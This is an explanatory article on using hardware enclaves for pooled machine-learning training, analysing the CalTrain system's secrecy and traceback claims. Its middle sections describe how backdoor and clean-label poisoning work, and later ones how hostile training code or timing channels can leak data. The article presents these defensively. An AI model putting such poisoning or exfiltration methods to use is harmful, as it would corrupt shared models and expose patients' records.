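# Trusted execution environments for accountable collaborative machine learning: protecting training data while tracing poisoned contributions

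## Pooled training, poisoned data and hardware enclaves

Collaborative machine learning trains one model on data that several organisations hold separately. Hospitals are the usual example. A cancer centre in Seattle can train a model only on its own patients, and the model would work better if it could also learn from patients in Boston, New York and Baltimore, according to Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025). Privacy law and the centres' own rules keep each set of records behind its own firewall. Four American centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) built a shared platform, the Cancer AI Alliance, to overcome these barriers. One of its eight pilot projects is a model meant to identify patients whose bone metastases need early radiation (Fred Hutch, 2026). Up to half of all patients with metastatic cancer develop bone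 metastases, too many to treat them all.

Every such project has contributors, who supply training data to the joint model, and an operator, often a cloud company, that runs the training server. The contributors do not trust the operator or one another with their data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how many organisations handle this today with contracts and ordinary cloud security. Hospitals, for example, pool records in a cloud that meets the US health-privacy rules and sign data-use agreements. This requires everyone to trust the cloud company, a requirement the technical alternatives try to remove.

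### Three arrangements for joint training

Federated learning sends a model to each site for training, so the records stay where they are. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* describes a brain-tumour model that 71 sites on six continents trained together. A server at the University of Pennsylvania sent every site the same initial model. Each site trained it for one epoch (one pass through its own scans) and returned the changed parameters. The server then computed a weighted average of the sites' parameters and sent it back to them for the next round.

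No scan leaves its hospital under this arrangement, and the contributors see only the shared model. The operator, however, sees every site's update, and updates leak information about the training data. According to *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022), an inquisitive operator can try to rebuild the original inputs, infer private attributes of the people in the data, or test whether a particular record was in the training set. One remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. Another is to average the updates inside protected hardware, which the Pennsylvania project did, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes such hardware. Federated learning also increases network traffic and waiting time, and Allen and colleagues say its models are less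 accurate than centrally trained ones.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a function f(x₁, …, xₙ) of their private inputs without anyone learning more than the output implies. A common method is secret sharing, which splits each input into shares held by different servers. For example, two hospitals can add their private numbers, 7 and 5, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits of each sum. The first hospital picks 52 at random and sends 52 to one server and 55 to another, since 52 + 55 = 107, which becomes 7. The second hospital splits 5 into 31 and 74 in the same way. Either share alone is just a random number. The first server adds its two shares and gets 83, and the second gets 129, which becomes 29. Together these make 112, which becomes 12, the correct total, and neither server has seen either hospital's number. Multiplication needs extra messages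 between the servers, and training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications.

Each operator sees random-looking shares, contributors see nothing of one another's data, and the data stays secret as long as the servers do not collude. Training small models this way is practical. *Privacy-preserving dataset combination and Lasso regression for healthcare predictions* reports a trial designed for Erasmus MC, a Rotterdam hospital, and the health insurer Achmea, using synthetic data in place of their records. The protocol fitted a regression model to two sets of 5,000 records, with 30 features between them, in under an hour. The method is much slower for large networks, where just running a language model with seven billion parameters, without training it, takes about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word), according to figures collected by Allen and colleagues.

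Contributors can also pool their records for central training inside an enclave. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated region of a computer whose code and data the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter, provided the hardware is secure. Each contributor encrypts its records and sends them to the operator's server, where the enclave decrypts them and trains on them. The operator sees only ciphertext, and contributors see the finished model but not each other's records. Since this is otherwise ordinary central training, it avoids the network traffic and lost accuracy of federated learning, and the only added overhead comes from the enclave. However, contributors have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever physically secures the server.

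### Poisoned and mislabelled data

All three arrangements protect contributors from one another's curiosity. None of them stops a contributor from sending bad data.

Data poisoning means planting training examples to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a contributor to a classifier that sorts scans into "tumour" and "clear" could label a batch of tumour scans "clear" so that the model misses more tumours. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while an instance-targeted attack changes its answer on a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers study backdoor attacks most.

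A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Our attacker might add a small white square to the corner of some tumour scans and label them "clear". The trained model then classifies ordinary scans correctly, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, but it labels any scan with the square "clear". *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) gives an example from access control, in which an attacker makes a face-recognition system identify chosen inputs as the company's chief executive. Rose and colleagues note that stealthy attacks can succeed with less than 1% of the training set. One small hospital among many could therefore supply enough poisoned data.

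A radiologist who looked through those poisoned scans would notice that their labels are wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this problem. The attacker adds the white square to scans that really are clear and leaves the label "clear" in place. Every label is now correct, but the model may still learn that the square means "clear". *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compares the two methods on text and finds that the clean-label version typically needs a much higher share of poisoned examples. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one way to improve the odds against image models, in which attackers first distort the images so that their natural features are harder to learn, then add the trigger.

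A lot of bad data comes from accidents rather than attacks. A tired clerk may enter "clear" for a tumour scan, or a script may collect photographs under the wrong name. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) reports an example from VGG-Face, a public set of celebrity photographs. Of the 1,000 images listed for the actor A.J. Buckley, only 49.7% showed him, 24.3% plainly showed somebody else, and 26.0% had dead links. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted the mislabelled images, but they could still push a model towards wrong answers.

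Gu and colleagues therefore expect bad data from malicious contributors, careless ones, and honest ones whose computers an intruder has taken over. All three look alike to the operator because each has valid credentials and sends its data through the proper channel.

### Why secrecy also hides bad data

Engineers usually fix bad training data by inspecting unusual examples and deleting the wrong ones. In joint training, nobody has permission to do this with the pooled data, because the arrangement is meant to let only the owner of each record view it. Gu and colleagues call this conflict between confidentiality and accountability a paradox, because the protection that hides patients' scans from the operator also hides poisoned scans.

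Stronger cryptography does not help here, because even multi-party protocols that force every participant to follow the prescribed steps will accept false records from a contributor who follows them. Rose and colleagues grant that automatic tests on the hidden inputs can stop some attacks but not all. They argue for adding traceback as a further defence once the model is in use, which means working back from a wrong prediction to the examples or contributors that caused it. A false accusation at this stage can have legal consequences for an innocent contributor.

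Federated learning makes traceback hard for a reason of its own, which lies in the averaging. In each round the server computes

θ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₖ

where θₖ stands for the parameters that site k returns, nₖ for the number of examples at that site, and n for the total. Take a single parameter and three hospitals of equal size that return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The server keeps 0.5. It would also have kept 0.5 if all three had returned 0.5, or for endless other combinations, so nobody can work back from the 0.5 to the hospital that sent 0.9. In the next round all three hospitals start from 0.5, and the odd value now shapes everybody's later updates as well. After some dozens of rounds, a wrong prediction has no visible thread leading to any one site, let alone to one scan.

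An operator could partly fix this by storing every site's update, and other researchers have worked on traceback for federated learning. But a stored update can be traced only to a hospital, not to a record. Secure aggregation, which hospitals adopt because updates can leak information about their data, also keeps the operator from collecting individual updates in the first place. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) recommends secure aggregation for joint hospital models and leaves it to governance to define who is responsible for what the shared model produces.

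Central training also blends its examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts one set of weights in thousands of small steps, each averaged over a handful of examples, and the weights don't show who contributed those examples. But in central training every record passes through a single program in one place, and that program can log where each record came from. CalTrain runs the program inside an enclave, so it can do this without showing the records to anybody.

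### How an enclave works

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read any program's memory. On a rented cloud machine, a hypervisor runs beneath the operating system. It divides one physical machine among several virtual ones and can read the memory of them all. Whoever controls either layer controls everything above it. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor protects from reads and writes by all outside software, including the operating system and hypervisor.

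Blocking other software from the enclave would do little to protect the data if it were stored unencrypted in the memory modules. The processor therefore encrypts what the enclave writes to memory and decrypts it when the enclave reads it back. The hypervisor and the host operating system never have the keys, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

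A remote hospital still has no reason to believe that any of this is happening, because the operator could run a normal program, call it an enclave and copy every scan to disk. Two further mechanisms address this problem, the first of which is measurement. When an enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the code being loaded, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the program. Depending on the design, the measurement also covers the firmware and system software that started earlier.

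The hospital then receives the measurement through remote attestation. The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a private key stored in the hardware. The hospital, or an attestation service acting for it, checks the signature to confirm that a genuine chip produced the report, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The contributors have read the training program and agreed on it beforehand, so the hospital knows which measurement to expect. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the result as assurance that a specific program is running inside a genuine enclave.

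In the last step, the hospital releases the key it used to encrypt its records. After verifying the report, it opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave and sends the key through it. If the operator had swapped in a program to copy the scans, the measurement would have been different and the hospital would have kept its key. The report is evidence only about the hardware and the code, not about whether the hospital's labels are right.

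Manufacturers protect different parts of a system. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015, protects part of a single process. The programmer moves the sensitive part of an application into the enclave. This leaves little code to trust, but splitting the application takes work, and early versions had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, which is very little for training a neural network. Later server chips raised the limit to hundreds of gigabytes, according to Mo and colleagues.

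A confidential virtual machine, such as one protected by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, puts the boundary around an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing training software runs in one with little or no change and can use about as much memory as the machine has. However, contributors must trust the whole operating system, because it sits inside the boundary and a flaw in any part of it could expose their data.

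Neither type helps much with large models as long as the graphics processor (GPU), which does nearly all the arithmetic in modern training, stays outside the protected environment. A confidential GPU is one that a remote party can check by attestation and that joins a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper chips, and it became generally available on the H100 in June 2024. The GPU starts in a protected state, the link between it and the main processor carries only encrypted traffic, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both sides pass attestation. The slowdown is small, at least for running models. Allen and colleagues cite under 7% for a language model with eight billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Outsiders have trouble checking the design because most of its components are closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*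 (2025) had to rely on traffic intercepted between the system's parts to study how it works.

### CalTrain and its six claims

CalTrain dates from 2018, when SGX was the practical choice and no confidential GPUs were on sale. Gu and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, named it for "Confidential and Accountable Training System". Contributors send encrypted examples to a server, where an enclave decrypts them and runs the early layers of the network. The enclave sends the resulting intermediate features (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) to the later layers, which run outside it, where they can use ordinary hardware acceleration. After training, another enclave runs every example through the finished network and stores a linkage record containing the example's label, its source, a hash of the original and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is the normalised vector that the network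 computes just before its softmax layer, the final step that turns scores into class probabilities. A user who finds a wrong prediction can compare the misclassified input's fingerprint with the stored ones and find out who supplied the closest matches. Those contributors hand over the few suspect originals only at this point, and these can be checked against the stored hashes to see whether they are the ones the model trained on.

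The design tries to resolve the conflict by keeping everything secret by default and disclosing a few examples when something goes wrong. Its success depends on six claims. Claims 1 to 3 concern secrecy, claims 4 and 5 concern blame, and all five depend on claim 6.

1. **The operator and the other contributors cannot read the data.** The examples arrive encrypted under each contributor's own key, and the keys go only to an enclave that has passed attestation. The class labels are an exception, since contributors agree to release them alongside the encrypted examples.

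2. **The features that leave the enclave reveal nothing useful.** Gu and colleagues reason that an operator who never sees the early layers cannot run them backwards to recover an image. They also let contributors measure the leakage after every epoch and move more layers inside if it is too high.

3. **The stored fingerprints reveal nothing useful.** Here the argument is that nobody holds both things an attacker would need. The operator might get hold of the fingerprints but lacks the complete network, while the contributors have the network but no access to the fingerprints.

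4. **The training examples closest to a misclassified input caused the error.** CalTrain measures closeness as the straight-line (L2) distance between fingerprints, and searches only among examples of the class that the model wrongly predicted. It treats nearness in this space as a sign of cause.

5. **The recorded source is the party to hold responsible.** The enclave authenticates each batch with the key of the contributor that sent it and discards anything from unregistered senders, so every example in the record has a name attached.

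6. **The hardware and its attestation hold.** Gu and colleagues assume that the operator cannot break into the processor package, that Intel's updates have closed the known holes, and that the code in the enclave does not leak through side channels such as timing or memory-access patterns.

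## How an enclave keeps pooled training data secret

CalTrain's first claim is that neither the operator nor the other contributors can read a contributor's examples. This secrecy depends on a series of steps that starts before anyone uploads a record.

### CalTrain's protocol

The contributors first agree on everything that will run inside the enclave, including the training algorithm, the code that processes the data and computes fingerprints, the network's architecture, and its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). The operator then starts the enclave, and each contributor uses remote attestation to check that it contains what they agreed on.

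If the check succeeds, a small program on the contributor's computer sends the enclave the symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts the contributor's examples. The program sends the key over a TLS connection, the kind that web browsers use.

The encrypted examples travel separately. Gu and colleagues use AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches an authentication tag to the ciphertext. Nobody without the key can compute a valid tag, and the enclave checks the tag before it decrypts anything. If an intruder on the operator's network adds fake scans to a hospital's upload, the enclave discards them because the intruder has no registered key and can't produce valid tags. It also discards real scans altered in transit. But an intruder who breaks into the hospital itself can use the hospital's key to get fake scans accepted. The enclave also holds that key, so a valid tag can't prove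 to outsiders whether the hospital or the enclave produced the data.

CalTrain shuffles the encrypted examples and groups them into mini-batches, so a single training step can use scans from several hospitals. The enclave decrypts each batch and augments it by randomly rotating, flipping or distorting the images, so that the model learns from more varied inputs. The operator would normally do this on the server, but here the enclave has to do it because the operator can't decrypt the images.

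When training ends, every contributor receives the finished model. The early layers have run only inside the enclave, and each contributor gets them encrypted under its own key, so the operator never has a complete model it can run.

Gu and colleagues found that using the enclave did not make the model less accurate. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. With or without the enclave, the smaller network classified about 77% of the test images correctly and the larger one about 83%.

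The operator still learns some things about the data, because each encrypted scan arrives with a readable label. The final layers, which run outside the enclave, use these labels to calculate the model's error. The operator can use them to count how many tumour scans each hospital sent, and if it can link an upload to a patient, it also learns the diagnosis. It could also change the labels, because the authentication check that Gu and colleagues describe covers the encrypted examples, and the error is calculated outside the enclave.

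Because of Intel's licensing rules for enclaves, the prototype also left out attestation and ran as if it had already succeeded. It did implement the TLS connection and the delivery of keys.

If every step works, CalTrain hides the images from the operator's staff and system software, from the other contributors, and from anyone listening on the network. The training program can still read the images, and everyone who receives the model gets something computed from them. CalTrain also doesn't hide which parts of memory the enclave uses.

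### Memory access patterns

Encrypting memory hides its contents but not the order in which a program reads it. SGX lets the operating system manage the enclave's memory in four-kilobyte blocks called pages. A hostile operating system can temporarily remove a page to find out when the enclave tries to use it. This is harmless if the program always reads the same pages in the same order, but many programs don't.

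A decision tree, for example, classifies a patient through a series of checks, with each result determining the next check. If the next check for patients over 60 is on one memory page and the one for younger patients is on another, the operator can learn a patient's age group from which page is accessed, without decrypting anything. By following the whole path, the operator can learn the diagnosis.

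*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) presents versions of several learning algorithms, including decision trees and neural networks, that avoid leaking private data through memory accesses. These algorithms are data-oblivious, meaning that the sequence of memory accesses doesn't depend on the private data. For a decision tree, the program reads every question at each level and keeps only the one it needs. It does this with a processor instruction that either copies a value or leaves the old one in place, and the two cases look the same from outside.

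The extra reading can take a lot of time. Ordinary classification with a tree that has ten levels of questions needs ten reads, one per level. If the tree is full, the oblivious version needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 reads.

Image networks are easier to protect because a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, visits the same pixels in the same order whether or not the scan shows a tumour. The leaks come from smaller operations, such as a rule that skips negative numbers or a search for the largest value in a patch, and programmers can rewrite these without branches. Gu and colleagues didn't do this for CalTrain, since they assume that the enclave's code has no such leaks. Even oblivious code would still be vulnerable to other side channels and physical attacks, which need separate defences.

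### Training code that leaks on purpose

Attestation lets contributors verify that the enclave is running the code they agreed on, but that code could be malicious. In CalTrain, a dishonest contributor who helps write the training program could make it hide other hospitals' scans in the model's weights, then extract the scans after receiving the model.

*DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training data an attacker can steal through a model's weights. Its example is a hospital that lets an outside developer train a model on its records, but the attacks would work just as well for a contributor. The crudest attack writes images directly into the weights. It fitted 17,060 CIFAR-10 images into a single model but made the model useless as a classifier, so an accuracy test would expose the theft. A subtler attack trains the model for its intended task while pushing its weights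 to resemble chosen images. It stole 2,470 images from CIFAR-10 and 53 from a set of 15,000 chest X-rays, and the model still worked.

CalTrain relies on contributors to read the code before training, which protects them only if they can understand it. Modern training depends on graphics drivers, communication libraries and training frameworks that change constantly, and some are closed-source. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) conclude in *IOValve* that users effectively have no basis for trusting the software that processes their data. In other projects, the developer refuses to show the code because the model is its main commercial asset.

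One compromise is to let contributors inspect only part of the program. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021), which is built on SGX, divides training between two kinds of enclave. The first kind reads a contributor's records and computes gradients, the directions in which each weight should change. Contributors inspect its code. The second kind combines the gradients and updates the model, and its code stays private to the developer.

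The developer's enclave shouldn't see any single contributor's gradient, because gradients can reveal training records. Citadel therefore adds random masks to the gradients, chosen so that the masks sum to zero. If two hospitals compute gradients of 3 and 5 for some weight and add masks of 61 and −61, they send 64 and −56. Each number looks random, but they add up to 8, the correct total. Citadel ran less than 1.73 times slower than the comparison systems. With 32 enclaves in parallel, it processed 4.7 to 19.6 times as much data per second as a single enclave.

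The masks fail if the second hospital colludes with the developer. The hospital knows its own gradient was 5, so together they can subtract it from 8 and recover the first hospital's 3. Zhang and colleagues also admit that a developer could design a model to retain its training data. They suggest keeping the finished model inside an enclave or asking a neutral authority to check it.

#### DLBox: restricting what training can do

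DLBox, the system that Hur and colleagues built, lets the developer keep all of its code private but accepts only certain kinds of training. It starts from the idea that honest training looks for patterns across a whole dataset and has no reason to single out one record. Three rules follow:

- **Augmentation:** every example must go through the same operations.
- **Gradients:** every gradient must come from the same calculation of the model's error, applied equally to each example.
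- **Updates:** the model can change only through these gradients, and all the examples must contribute.

To enforce the rules, DLBox runs the developer's code and keeps the data in separate processes inside a confidential virtual machine. The developer's code holds only references to the scans, which it uses to request operations from a trusted copy of the training library. DLBox records every operation on every example. Before training, it checks that these records match across all examples, and it releases the model only if the training followed the rules.

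This added 4% to training time on average for image models. The worst case was 38%, for a very small network. On language models of up to 1.3 gigabytes, the average was about 2%. However, Hur and colleagues used an ordinary graphics processor and assumed it was trustworthy, so these figures don't include any time needed to protect it.

Hur and colleagues report that the number of stolen images fell to zero for the attacks described above, but they did not measure this. They entered zeros because the rules forbid those attacks. They also describe a way around the rules. A developer who already knows a distinctive feature of a patient can write a function that blanks out every scan without that feature. The function treats all scans equally, as the rules require, but the model then learns from only one person.

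The rules also exclude some legitimate training methods. Engineers often train a model on rare cases several times per epoch, and a hospital with few examples of an unusual tumour might well want to do this. The update rule currently forbids it, though Hur and colleagues say it could allow equal repetition within a class.

#### Citadel++: isolating the code and adding noise

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, assume that the developer's code is hostile. Their system, Citadel++, runs the code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The part of the code that reads records has no network access except to the trusted program that started it. This part runs in a new process for every training step, with a clean set of files and only the records for that step, so it can't accumulate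 records across steps.

The code still has to send out gradients, and it could hide records in them. Citadel++ therefore limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise, a method called differential privacy. It adds the noise by changing the masks so that they add up to the noise instead of zero. In the earlier example, masks of 63 and −61 add up to 2, so the hospitals send 66 and −56, which total 10. If the second hospital colludes with the developer and subtracts its own 5, they get 5 instead of the first hospital's real gradient of 3, and they can't tell how much of that 5 is noise.

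A developer could try to average the noise away by repeating the training many times. To prevent this, the service that holds the decryption keys deletes them after handing them to the training enclaves, so another run requires the contributors' consent.

The guarantee is less convincing where it relies on differential privacy, which limits one record's influence by limiting the gradient computed from it. The hostile code has access to all of a step's records, so it might be able to copy one patient's details into every gradient in the batch. The published design doesn't make clear what would prevent this.

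The sandbox's fixed overhead matters less for larger models, which spend most of their time on arithmetic. With 64 examples per step, the sandbox accounted for 44.3% of the time per step for a tiny digit classifier, 8.8% for a small image network, and 3.6% for RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model. Citadel++ can also use a confidential GPU, which reduced the time to compute RoBERTa's gradients by 93.9% compared with 12 processor cores. CalTrain's SGX enclaves could not use one.

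#### Signals through timing

Code in a sandbox can leak data without sending a message. It could run heavy computation to signal a 1 and pause to signal a 0, while a colluding program on the same machine measures the slowdown. Security researchers call this a covert channel, and most sandbox designs, including Citadel++, don't fully address it.

IOValve, a system by Lee and colleagues, moves the boundary of the sandbox to the network cable. The untrusted software has whole machines to itself, and a separate programmable network card controls everything that leaves them. The card sends encrypted packets of fixed size at fixed intervals and fills the gaps with dummy data, so an observer sees the same traffic whatever the software does. IOValve increased the time to fine-tune (further train) two Llama 3 language models by 2.1% to 4.1%. It requires users to trust the cloud company's hardware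 and the physical security of its data centres.

All of these systems are easiest to use when the code doesn't need to change during training. In practice, engineers watch how the error falls, adjust the learning rate, and look at examples that cause trouble. Ordinary attestation covers only the enclave's starting state, not these later changes. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, handle them much as DLBox does, by giving the engineer references to data that stays in the protected part. A policy limits what information can come out. The system then produces a cryptographic proof that the session followed the policy, without revealing the engineer's code. The system slowed the fine-tuning of language models by less than 5% and data analysis by less than 17%.

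### What the finished model reveals

Even if an enclave works perfectly and its code does only what it should, the model it produces still depends on the training data. Hur and colleagues argue that no training method can avoid this, since a model that learned nothing from the data would be useless. CalTrain gives the model to every contributor, so each can study it for as long as they like.

Model inversion is an attack that tries to reconstruct training data from the model. The attacker picks a class, starts with a random image, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the model more confident that the image belongs to the class. The result may look like a particular person if each class is one person, as in face recognition, but for a class like "tumour" it is more likely to be a blurred mixture of many patients' images.

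Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. An attacker can train similar models with and without certain records, measure how their confidence differs, and use the results to test the real model. If the training set contains only cancer patients, finding that a person's record was in it reveals that the person had cancer.

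Gu and colleagues acknowledge that contributors could try model inversion or membership inference, but they expect neither to work well. Model inversion had succeeded on decision trees and on networks with at most one hidden layer, and they speculate that deeper networks make the search too difficult. Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record, and CalTrain's contributors never see each other's records.

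The argument about membership inference is weak. Patients change hospitals and take their scans with them, so a hospital in Seattle may hold a scan that a hospital in Boston contributed. Insurers also hold copies of records. Membership inference is dangerous because it lets someone who has an ordinary record learn something new about the person. Zhang and colleagues, who designed Citadel, list membership inference and data extraction by the developer among the attacks it doesn't prevent.

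The argument about inversion has held up better for image classifiers. Hur and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from several networks, including the 18-layer ResNet18, and recovered none in 100 attempts. They counted an image as recovered only if a second model classified it correctly and its pixels were close enough to the original. But these attacks used no additional data, and Hur and colleagues expect that an attacker with a similar dataset could partly reconstruct images. Every contributor to a joint model has such a dataset in its own records, so the failed attempts are limited evidence about the attackers CalTrain must defend against.

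Language models can memorise their training data, contrary to Gu and colleagues' claim that models don't explicitly do so unless somebody alters the training algorithm to make them. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including names and phone numbers.

CalTrain also lets contributors download the partly trained model after every epoch, so they can check how much information leaves the enclave. Comparing two of these copies shows the combined effect of all the examples in an epoch. Gu and colleagues dismiss one further attack partly because it needs a continuous supply of updates during training and contributors receive only the final model, but the downloads conflict with that second claim. A large dataset gives some protection, since Hur and colleagues report that it is almost impossible to reconstruct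 images from gradients averaged over ten examples. Still, anyone running CalTrain should count the downloads as part of what it reveals.

### Differentially private training

Gu and colleagues suggest that contributors who want more protection could switch to differentially private training. They didn't test this, but CalTrain wouldn't need to be redesigned for it because it can use any training algorithm.

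Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. Suppose a membership test wrongly flags 1% of people whose records were not in the training set, and δ is small enough to ignore. With ε = 1, the test can correctly flag at most 2.7% of the people whose records were in the set, so a positive result is weak evidence of membership. That maximum rises to 20% with ε = 3 and nearly 100% with ε = 5.

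The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for every example at each training step and shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen limit C. If C is 2, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to a quarter of its size. DP-SGD then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C, which hides what remains of any individual's effect. Every step reveals a little more about the data, so the software keeps a running total of this privacy loss and stops training when it reaches the agreed ε.

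The main drawback of DP-SGD is lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained their three models for 1,000 steps at different levels of privacy. All three reached or approached the accuracy of ordinary training, and they were more accurate when privacy was weaker. But two were small, and the third, RoBERTa, was pretrained on other text and only needed fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues chose it because training larger models from scratch with DP-SGD is known to hurt accuracy.

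A low limit C throws away useful information, and a high one requires more noise. When Chen and colleagues set the limit high enough to leave at least 75% of the gradients intact, the noise stopped their digit classifier from learning. The model also learns little from rare cases, such as a tumour that only two or three patients have, because it can't depend much on any one patient.

Citadel++ also protects the data by adding noise at each training step and subtracting part of the previous step's noise, which only the enclave knows. This lets it use more noise per step (about 3.3 times as much if it subtracts 70%) without adding more to the final model. In a test on handwritten digits, its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary differentially private training.

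The same method also limits the influence of poisoned examples, but the limit rises exponentially with their number. Suppose a clean model has a 0.1% chance of labelling a certain tumour scan "clear". If ε = 1 and we again ignore δ, one poisoned example can raise this chance to at most 0.27%. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the limit by e, so five can raise the chance to at most 15%, and with seven there is practically no limit.

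Real attackers can use far more than seven poisoned examples. Poisoning 0.5% of a 50,000-image training set takes 250. The attack might still fail, because the formula describes the worst case and shrinking the gradients could weaken a real backdoor considerably. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and they rely on separate checks of the datasets to keep bad data out. Contributors could instead apply differential privacy to whole hospitals to limit each one's influence on the model. But with only four hospitals, the model would then learn very little from any of them.

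## Running part of the network outside the enclave

Claim 2 is that the intermediate features that leave CalTrain's enclave reveal nothing useful about the training images. CalTrain runs only the early layers inside because the enclaves of 2018 couldn't use a GPU and had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. Software could move encrypted pages to and from ordinary memory, but this was slow. In the larger network Gu and colleagues tested, each of the first three layers outputs 100,352 numbers per image, or about 0.4 megabytes. With 128 images per batch, each layer's output would take about 51 megabytes, so the outputs of three layers would exceed the protected memory. Gu and colleagues expected protected accelerators soon, and splitting the network let them train larger models in the meantime.

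### One training step

Gu and colleagues call the layers inside the enclave the FrontNet and the layers outside it the BackNet. The enclave decrypts and augments a batch of images x. It then computes the features f = F(x; θ), where θ are the FrontNet's weights, and copies f into ordinary memory. The BackNet turns f into class probabilities and compares them with the readable labels to get the error L.

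The BackNet then calculates how L would change with each of its own weights and with each number in f. It sends the second result, ∂L/∂f, back into the enclave, which applies the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂f · ∂f/∂θ

The enclave uses this signal to adjust the FrontNet, and each side updates its own weights. The operator never sees an image or θ, but it sees f for every image in every epoch and supplies the signal that trains the FrontNet.

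### The exposure test

Early layers mostly detect edges and outlines, so their output can look like a faint copy of the input image. To find out how many layers need to stay inside the enclave, CalTrain uses a test from *YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier system by largely the same team for running trained models.

The features at each layer form a stack of grids called feature maps. The test turns each map into an image and gives it to a second classifier, trained beforehand, which also classifies the original picture. If a map still looks like the original, the two sets of class probabilities should be similar. The test measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

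D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that the second classifier gives to class k for the original, and qₖ the probability it gives for the map. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. For comparison, the test also calculates the divergence between p and a uniform guess, which gives every class the same probability, as someone who had seen nothing might do. A layer passes if even its most revealing map has a divergence at least as high as that of the uniform guess.

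Suppose the second classifier gives a scan a 90% chance of being "tumour" and 10% of being "clear". The uniform guess of 50% each has a divergence of 0.37. A map that it rates 80% "tumour" scores 0.04, so its layer fails. One that it rates 30% scores 0.79, which is high enough to pass.

Gu and colleagues ran the test on an 18-layer network after each of 12 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. In every epoch, the lowest divergence at each of the first three layers was close to zero, so some of their maps still showed the picture. After layer 4, the scores rose to the level of the uniform guess or higher. They concluded that the enclave should hold the first four layers. The fourth is a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two patch. The weights change during training, so contributors can repeat the test after every epoch.

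Putting more layers in the enclave makes training slower. An epoch took 6% longer with two convolutional layers inside and 22% longer with all ten, the only layers in this network with weights. The recommended split, with three convolutional layers inside, added 8.1% to the epoch time. Gu and colleagues suspect the slowdown occurs because a compiler option for faster arithmetic has no effect on enclave code.

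These percentages probably don't apply to a server with a GPU. Gu and colleagues tested on a server with an Intel i7-6700 processor and mention no GPU, so the layers outside the enclave apparently ran on the same processor as those inside. Judging by the published layer sizes, the three convolutional layers inside the enclave do about 29% of the network's multiplications. Even if a GPU did the rest instantly, training would be only about 3.5 times faster than on the processor alone. Gu and colleagues suggest saving some of the enclave's work by freezing the early layers once they have settled, since these tend to settle before the later ones.

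CalTrain matched the accuracy of unprotected training in runs with only two layers in the enclave, a split that fails the exposure test. Moving the split shouldn't change the accuracy, because each layer computes the same thing inside or outside the enclave, but no single run combined the reported accuracy with the recommended protection.

### Rebuilding images from features

A feature map can look nothing like the original picture and still contain all the information needed to rebuild it. For example, a photographic negative might well pass the exposure test, but anyone can turn it back into the picture. The test also examines each map separately, while an attacker can combine all 128 maps. In the 18-layer network, the enclave takes in 2,352 numbers per image and sends out 25,088, so the features could retain a lot of detail.

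In designing YerbaBuena, Gu and colleagues recognised this problem. They distinguish features that visibly resemble the input, which the test detects, from features that an attacker could use to reconstruct it. They argue that reconstruction requires either the FrontNet's weights or the ability to run chosen images through the FrontNet. YerbaBuena blocks both by encrypting the weights and rejecting any image that lacks a valid authentication tag. This is reasonable when one user owns the data, the model and the key.

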